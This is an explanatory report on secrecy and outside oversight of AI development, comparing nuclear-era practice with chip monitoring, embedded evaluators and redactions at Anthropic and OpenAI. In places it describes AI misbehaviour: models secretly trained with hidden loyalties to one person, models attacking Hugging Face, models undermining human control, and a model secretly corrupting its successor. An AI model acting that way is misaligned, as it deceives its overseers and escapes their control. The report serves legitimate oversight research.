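Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, analysts at RAND, answered in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the nuclear comparison misleads. A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, so a crisis would tempt both sides to act early. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold adds that a state might not know when to strike. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't detect a better algorithm, so a state might sabotage a harmless project or miss a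 dangerous one.

Hendrycks has replied that the alternatives to deterrence look worse. Even if his critics are right about MAIM, their objections do not support secrecy. A rival that cannot see a project may attack it on suspicion alone. A visible project with published limits might still alarm China, but Chinese leaders would have limits to check it against.

Katzke and Futerman make a related point in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024): the assumption that makes a race attractive also makes it self-defeating. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give one country overwhelming power. If so, the loser would have strong reason to go to war over it, and the winner's own government might use it to escape democratic control. The argument is weaker if AI brings large but ordinary advantages, as most technologies do, though a crash programme would then be less urgent too.

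### Fewer people who can refuse

A single project would also concentrate power inside the country that built it. Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively opposed centralising in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It was unsure whether one project would be safer from theft, since better security might come with more determined attackers. Its main worry was losing the check that several companies can place on one another, because a sole project has no competitor whose customers, engineers and lobbyists might object to what it does.

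*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains why this would be worse with AI than with bombs. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and they can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer people. Developers might train a model to serve one person secretly while it appeared to obey the law. Outside researchers could search for such hidden loyalties if they were allowed to study the model.

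No country has yet had a coup of this kind, which would require AI that can replace large numbers of officials and soldiers. But it could happen even if nobody had bad intentions at the start. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when its original purpose lapsed, but a secret AI project might do much of its research with AI systems that could not resign.

Fewer employees would also inform on a classified project, because they could go to prison for it, whereas the people who spoke to Mills risked their jobs. Hugging Face could still have announced that it had been attacked, but the government might have refused to confirm that the attackers came from its own laboratory. Other companies would then have been slower to learn what to defend against.

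Corporate secrecy has some of the same faults, because a company can also silence its staff and hide an accident. But a company faces lawsuits, competitors and regulators that a secret government programme could largely avoid. For supporters of public control, openly regulating several companies may be better than replacing them with a secret state project.

### Can the government classify AI research?

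The US government can classify the work of a national project fairly easily, because it may classify information that it owns, produces or controls. It has much less power over research that private citizens do with their own money. The executive order on classification also excludes basic scientific research not clearly related to national security.

The First Amendment to the Constitution protects scientific papers as speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. The injunction against *The Progressive* is a rare exception, and no higher court decided whether it was constitutional.

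Congress could try to write a law that made new AI ideas secret from birth, like the Restricted Data rule behind that injunction, but the law would restrict far more speech than one about bomb designs and would be harder to define. When Congress passed the Restricted Data rule, nearly everyone who knew how to build a bomb had worked for the government, and the same act banned private ownership of fissile material. AI researchers work all over the world and have published their basic methods for decades.

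Computer code is a less certain case because it both expresses ideas and instructs a machine. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. An appeals court panel ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. No court has settled whether a model's weights count as speech. Weights are long lists of numbers that hardly anyone can read, so officials would probably find them easier to restrict than a paper. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 did not stop anyone from discussing how the models worked.

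The NSA has tried to control private cryptography before. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two inventors' patent applications for encryption devices, but lifted them within months, after protests. That year the Justice Department advised that using arms export rules to stop cryptographers from publishing was unconstitutional. The NSA then persuaded some researchers to send it their papers before publication.

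In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, devised a new kind of encryption, which the agency kept secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently devised the same method in 1977 and published it as RSA. GCHQ did not admit that it had been first until 1997. Others could likewise rediscover the encryption findings of 2026, especially since two companies had made theirs independently.

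Agreements are legally safer than bans. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review, although his book contained no classified information. If the NSA required clearances for AI cryptography, researchers would probably have to make similar promises, and the government would seldom need to ask a court to block publication. A company could refuse, but it might hesitate to offend officials who can delay its next model under rules the company has never been allowed to publish.

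The government would face other obstacles if it tried to take over the companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires compensation for property taken for public use, and the Court has held that trade secrets can count as such property. A national project would therefore need either willing companies or an act of Congress, which would be hard to pass without a public debate.

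### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Sophia Hatz, a political scientist, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them into four areas: the early development of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful despite the large differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which often lead critics to reject them. In her view, comparisons give researchers concepts for describing a strategic problem, help them recognize policies that have failed before, and make radical proposals easier to take seriously.

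The differences between nuclear weapons and AI are also instructive. The American plan of 1946 to put the world's uranium under international ownership depended on nobody being able to make a bomb without uranium or thorium. Anyone who proposes a similar plan for AI has to ask what would take uranium's place.

Advanced chips are the best candidate for an AI input that states could control. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022. But chips have many ordinary uses, smugglers can carry them in a suitcase, and customers can rent them over the internet from another country. They also improve every year, and developers find ways to do more with fewer of them. A chip shortage can slow a rival for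 a while, but it is not proof that the rival has no programme.

| Mechanism | Nuclear weapons | AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A success tells rivals that the goal is reachable | Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work | The Riemann proof showed what an unreleased model could do | Yes |
| Silence gives a secret away | Georgy Flerov noticed that Western papers had stopped | Rivals may notice that companies have paused a line of research | Yes |
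| Secrecy hides dangers from outsiders | Soviet villagers did not know why they had to leave | Hugging Face was attacked by models it did not know existed | Yes |
| A scarce material slows imitation | Uranium and the plants to enrich it | Advanced chips | Partly |
| A test reveals the weapon | American aircraft detected fallout from the first Soviet bomb | Training a model produces no fallout | No |
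| The state owns the weapon from the start | Governments paid for the factories | Private companies built the models and sell access to them | No |

Because private companies develop advanced AI, a government that wanted to make it secret now would have to restrict knowledge that their employees already have. General Groves built the atomic bomb industry from almost nothing, so he could decide at the outset what each employee would learn. Many AI researchers are also foreigners. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degrees in China, slightly more than had taken them in the United States. Since security clearances normally go only to citizens, a secret project would have to exclude many of the people it needed, and some of them might go to work for a rival. The Manhattan Project took the opposite risk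 by relying on refugees and a British team. It gained the physicist Hans Bethe, but also Klaus Fuchs, who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

AI is also useful to so many people that its owners lose money by hiding it. The United States could keep a bomb in a bunker and still get most of its value, but a company earns nothing from a model that nobody uses. Unlike states with bombs, companies therefore have a reason to release their models, and to release them too early.

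Officials also cannot easily separate a model's dangerous abilities from its harmless ones, whereas they could separate a bomb's design from the basic physics in the Smyth Report. A model that is good enough at mathematics to prove famous theorems may also be good enough to find a weakness in a cipher. The government can ask a company not to use the model for cryptography, but unless the government restricts the model itself, it has to trust every user to comply.

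## Ways to check a programme without publishing its secrets

Outsiders can often check whether a programme is safe or lawful without learning the secrets worth keeping. Governments have let selected legislators read secret files, released records after a fixed time, protected employees who report wrongdoing and admitted foreign inspectors. AI companies have begun to let outside researchers work in their offices. How well each method works depends on who sees what, what they may tell others, and who can stop them.

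### A committee with clearance

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made the country's nuclear weapons. The committee had nine members from each chamber and a staff with security clearances. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could send bills to both chambers, which joint committees normally can't do. It was a far stronger overseer than the few legislators who funded the Manhattan Project or those who are now told about waived special access programmes.

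The committee often used this strength to ask for more weapons. After the first Soviet test in 1949, the AEC's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, lobbied President Truman to build it, and Truman decided to go ahead. The committee was also close to the agency. James Ramey, who had run the committee's staff, became one of the AEC's five commissioners in 1962. The committee sometimes pushed the AEC further than it wanted to go, but both bodies wanted nuclear energy to expand, so neither was likely to ask whether it should.

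The committee did inform the public when it chose to. In 1957 it held open hearings on radioactive fallout, at which scientists disagreed about the danger from weapons tests without revealing bomb designs. Critics still complained that the committee promoted the industry it was meant to oversee, and in 1977 Congress abolished it and divided its work among several committees.

Oversight can also lead to leaks. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington. The committee's staff had sent it to him for comment, and the FBI never found it.

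### Releasing records later

Under the White House order on classification, most American records become public automatically after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption. The delay protects a secret while it is most useful to an enemy, and officials who expect historians to read their papers may behave better. But the rule does not cover Restricted Data, and agencies have considerable influence over what else stays closed.

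In 2006 the historian Matthew Aid discovered that agencies had also been removing documents from the open shelves of the National Archives for years, including some that scholars had already copied. Government auditors examined a sample of the removals and found that about a quarter were clearly improper.

An independent body can reduce this conflict of interest. In 1992 Congress created a board of five private citizens to decide which records of President Kennedy's assassination the public could see. The law presumed that every record should be released. An agency that wanted to withhold one had to give the board evidence that releasing it would cause harm, and only the president could overrule the board. Congress could create a similar board for the records of old weapons programmes, though its members would need clearances and some technical help.

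Releasing records after a fixed period comes too late to change the decision or protect anyone from its effects. Families near Hanford learned in 1986 that the site had released radioactive iodine in the 1940s. Records about public health could be released much sooner than weapon designs, because people who were exposed need to know while a doctor can still help.

### Reporting from inside

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear plant near Dimona. He secretly photographed the plant and gave the pictures to the *Sunday Times*, which published his account in October 1986. Experts who studied his evidence thought Israel might have made 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, many more than most outsiders had assumed. Before the paper published his account, Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage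 in a closed trial, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

Some of what he revealed, such as the layout of the underground plant, could have helped an attacker, and Israeli voters did not need it to debate whether their country should have the bomb. But it is hard to see what legal channel would have served him. He objected to the policy itself, which his superiors and the government supported, and whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking or danger.

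Legal channels can also fail when a senior official blocks a complaint. American intelligence staff may take an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who checks it before it goes to Congress. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The House Intelligence Committee learned of the complaint from the inspector general, and the government released it after a public row.

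For AI employees, the problem has been contracts that could stop them from speaking out. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the condition after the news site Vox reported it.

A 2025 California law forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to punish certain employees for warning the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it each month what they are doing about the report. The law does not protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper. Its protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger must rely on more general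 laws.

### What inspectors can find out

International inspectors can learn more than a government intends to show them. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, in 1990. The IAEA took samples from the plant. Plutonium produces the element americium as it ages, so inspectors can use the proportion of americium to estimate when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, a discrepancy the inspectors found without seeing a weapon or a design.

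In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, but left the treaty ten years later and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors can do little about a refusal except report it to other governments, which then have to decide what to do.

A country may also refuse inspections because they would expose secrets useful in a war (the transparency-security trade-off). Limiting what the instruments can show reduces this problem. Chemical weapons inspectors can set their equipment to compare a sample only with a library of banned substances. The equipment then shows whether any of these is present without identifying the other chemicals, so a company can keep its commercial recipes secret.

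### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Nuclear warheads are harder to check, because the shape and materials that prove a warhead is real are secret. In a 2014 article in *Nature*, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method based on zero-knowledge proofs, a technique from computer science that lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

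Suppose a treaty requires a country, the host, to dismantle a certain type of warhead, and an inspector wants to be sure that each item the host presents is real. Both sides first agree on a template, a warhead they trust to be genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a missile on duty. A test then shows whether each item matches the template.

A machine fires neutrons through the item at a set of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons than light ones, so the counts would normally form a picture of the warhead's interior. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with counts that are the reverse of the picture, so a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total.

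| Detector | Preloaded count | Neutrons through a real warhead | Total | Neutrons through a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 50 | 120 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

The inspector sees only the totals. If they are all 100, the item matches the template. A matching item of any other design would also produce totals of 100, so the result doesn't reveal the design. The fake is missing some dense material in front of the first detector, so the total there is 120, which shows that the fake doesn't match.

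The host might cheat by preloading the detectors to suit the fake. It would prepare one honest set for the template and another with 50 in the first detector instead of 70, so that the fake also reaches 100. The inspector counters this by tossing a coin to decide which set goes with which item. If the sets are swapped, the first detector reads 80 for the template and 120 for the fake. The host has a one in two chance of escaping detection once, and about a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row.

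Real counts also vary by chance, typically by about the square root of their average. With an average of 100, a reading of 120 could be due to chance. If every number is a hundred times larger, the fake gives 12,000 instead of 10,000, while chance typically shifts the count by only about 100.

This variation could reveal the secret. If the host always loaded exactly 70, only the 30 neutrons that came through the warhead would vary, and repeated tests would show a spread of about 5 instead of 10. The inspector could use that spread to work out the 30. The preloaded counts must therefore also vary at random, as if they came from a neutron source.

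The inspector must never see the preloaded counts. The host could also reveal secrets by accident, because if a real warhead sits slightly crooked, the totals will differ from 100 and reveal something about its design. Glaser and different colleagues showed in 2016 that the method worked on arrangements of metal cubes, but this is a much simpler task than checking a real warhead in a military building. The test also depends completely on the template, and it cannot find warheads that the host has hidden elsewhere.

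### Checking AI agreements

Researchers have suggested similar comparisons for AI. A chip could regularly record a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code computed from the model's weights that does not reveal them. An inspector would later pick some of these records, and a computer that both sides trusted would repeat those parts of the training and report only whether the fingerprints matched. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out a version in 2023. Inspectors could examine just a sample of the chips. If a developer misused 1% of its chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one misused chip about 95% of the time.

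Like the warhead test, this cannot catch what nobody has declared. Several proposals would therefore have inspectors register each advanced chip at the factory, before it is sold. A nearby computer could later check roughly where a registered chip was by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives two thousandths of a second after the message is sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 would require some means of checking the location of exported chips.

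A covert project might still use smuggled chips, but a large project is hard to hide. A hundred thousand chips, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and other equipment, would draw about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Satellites could look for the cooling plant and power lines, and intelligence agencies could compare a region's electricity use with the factories it is supposed to have. But a government could disguise the site as an aluminium smelter, or split the chips among many small sites.

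In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker, a researcher at RAND, and four colleagues described six largely independent ways of checking compliance with AI agreements. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, through channels such as interviews and whistleblowing. If each had a 30% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, all six together would have an 88% chance. But a government that frightened its scientists into silence could defeat interviews and whistleblowing together. Some of the technology does not exist yet.

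Methods that rely on people may get weaker if a company or government lets AI systems do most of its research, because there would be fewer people to interview and fewer who might come forward. If each of a project's 1,000 employees has a one in a thousand chance of informing in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. With 100 employees, the chance is under 10%.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, listed about 400 open research questions, many of them on how to build an "Off Switch", the ability to monitor and halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI will probably cause human extinction on its present course, but they argue that an Off Switch would also help against terrorism. They note that AI projects are now visible to other countries because the most advanced training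 needs many thousands of chips, and that this could change. In November 2025 Scher and others at the institute proposed a treaty that would put any cluster of more than about 16 leading chips under supervision. Such a low limit would make AI projects harder to hide, but it would also bring many harmless laboratories and businesses under inspection.

### Outside evaluators in AI companies

No such treaty exists, so the most thorough checks on AI developers are ones the companies have agreed to. Evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model might also do harm inside the company long before anyone outside could test it. Apollo,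 which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, hoped to become an embedded evaluator and so stood to gain from this argument, but the point about timing is sound.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said it had begun giving six people from METR, a non-profit, access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. METR will instead examine the information and publish its conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require narrow redactions.

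Anthropic compared the arrangement to the government examiners who work full time inside large banks. Like the examiners, METR can see a great deal, but it can only publish what it finds or leave, while a bank examiner's agency can fine the bank or restrict its business.

It also depends on the companies' goodwill. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees for its assessments, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI companies have given it access to models and free computing. METR openly acknowledges that this affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR let companies withdraw from the exercise without public notice, seldom contested redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to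 defend nor very relevant. These may have been sensible compromises for a pilot project, but METR has to be invited back, whereas the Joint Committee had the power to demand information from the agency it oversaw.

Like the Joint Committee, an evaluator can lose secrets. In March 2026 thieves stole a digital key that gave METR access to public AI models. In May attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through an opening it had left by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and says it has since spent more on security.

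### Anthropic's redactions in November 2026

The hardest test of this kind of access so far came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because AI systems that build better AI systems could improve faster than anyone can make them safe.

Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some of what METR saw, including the computing power used for different kinds of training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It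 thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the missing material included METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

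Anthropic's reason is serious, because if the evidence showed competitors how to speed up their research, publishing it would worsen the danger METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each purpose mattered. METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have good reason to want to see it.

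Access revealed something the public could not have found. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used the private data to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one measure. The public statement was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but made the company sound more certain than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thinks the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

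In an earlier review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, and METR found by going through the evidence that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Because of the redactions in November, nobody outside METR and Anthropic could check METR's own reasoning in the same way.

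Six weeks before the assessment, Ajeya Cotra had warned about this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She works at METR but was giving her own views. She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. She also thinks that publishing evidence shows which evaluators are good. Scientists do not yet agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator cannot just check a company against a standard. The November report fell well short of her test, though METR did not make the redactions.

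A second reader with access to the full text could judge what the public is missing. METR did this for one of Anthropic's own reports, reading it with and without redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Now that METR is the author, someone else would have to fill that role. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full assessment. A congressional committee would have legal power that METR lacks, though most committees would need outside expertise, which METR could supply. The material would still have to be kept secret, and voters would have to trust the committee.

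### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms do not meet Altman's promise.

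METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting.

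Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows how narrow this access can be. For six weeks, Transluce staff approved by OpenAI may study a few models and some of OpenAI's internal tests. They can ask for more, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. But Transluce may not publish any results about the models the public knows least about, those that exist only inside the company. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent, but not to the public.

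Conversations with employees are restricted too. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion with an employee who contacts it and is not on an approved list. Someone worried about a manager is unlikely to speak up on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

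| Assessment | What the evaluator sees | What the company can block | What the evaluator can still disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, for METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part, or the whole review | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information | Whether its findings depended on hidden evidence |
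| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected safety tests | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused |

The first row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written under older terms. Anthropic could have suppressed that review entirely but removed nothing. Under the November terms it could redact only non-public information, yet it removed most of the important evidence. The outcomes probably differed because the October reviewers had read one report, whereas METR's November team had seen data that a competitor would want. Deeper access can therefore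 lead to heavier redaction, and a contract that forbids a veto does not guarantee that the public will learn more.

### Rules for AI that helps to build AI

Laws could require some of this information from every developer. California already makes the largest developers send a state agency summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, normally every three months, and these summaries are not public records. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that companies tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models.

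Officials could then compare companies, which voluntary assessments make difficult. But the figures would need careful definition. A company might report that AI writes nearly all of its code, which would not show how much faster its research was going. METR had the private data and was still unsure whether the speed-up was nearer 1.3 or 3, so an official relying on a short form would probably estimate it less accurately.

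The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants companies to give the public access to the models themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested a legal waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days of that period. Millions of users would find faults that a few testers had missed, and the public would see how capable AI had become.

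Patel expects the gap between public and internal models to widen by default, since releasing a model takes effort that a company could spend on the next one. The gap also matters more as progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, a three-month delay hides as much progress as a six-month delay did before.

The obvious objection to releasing a model is that somebody might trick it into helping with a biological weapon, and the company cannot take back the advice. Patel replies that companies should build safeguards before release, and that a model too dangerous for the public is far too dangerous to build its own successor. He compares keeping such a model in the laboratory to leaving a vicious dog at home with a baby.

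His reply works well if the fear is that the model itself is untrustworthy, because monitoring that cannot spot a model doing something harmful for a customer may also miss a model secretly corrupting the next one. It works less well if the danger comes from users. A few hundred vetted researchers are much less likely to include someone who wants a biological weapon than a billion members of the public are, so a company could reasonably trust the researchers, but not the public, with a model. A company eager to start its 90 days would also be tempted to release a model before the safeguards were ready.

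Patel accepts that public versions might refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them for it. This would make release safer, but users could not test the ability that the waiting period concerns. A public release would still reveal many other faults, but embedded evaluators would have to study how the unrestricted version behaved when building its successor.

The table compares the main ways of checking a secret programme.

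| Method | What it protects | Whom it informs | Who or what can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared legislative committee | Nearly all details | A few legislators and their staff | Officials who withhold information, or members who share their aims |
| Timed declassification | Secrets while they are most useful to an enemy | Historians and later voters | Agencies that win exemptions, and delay |
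| Protected whistleblowing | Everything except the reported problem | Inspectors, regulators or legislators | Fear of punishment, or an official who holds the complaint back |
| International inspection | Anything outside the agreed sites and measurements | Other governments | A state that refuses entry or hides a site |
| Zero-knowledge warhead test | The warhead's design | The inspecting country | A false template, or warheads hidden elsewhere |
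| Monitoring of chips and power | Model weights and training methods | Parties to an agreement | Smuggled chips, or methods that need fewer of them |
| Embedded evaluators | Evidence the company redacts | The evaluators fully, the public in part | The company, through limits on access and publication |
| Disclosure of AI use in research | Technical details | Government officials | Vague measures and selective reporting |
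| Public deployment before internal use | Training methods, and weights if security holds | Anyone who uses the model | A public version that differs from the internal one |
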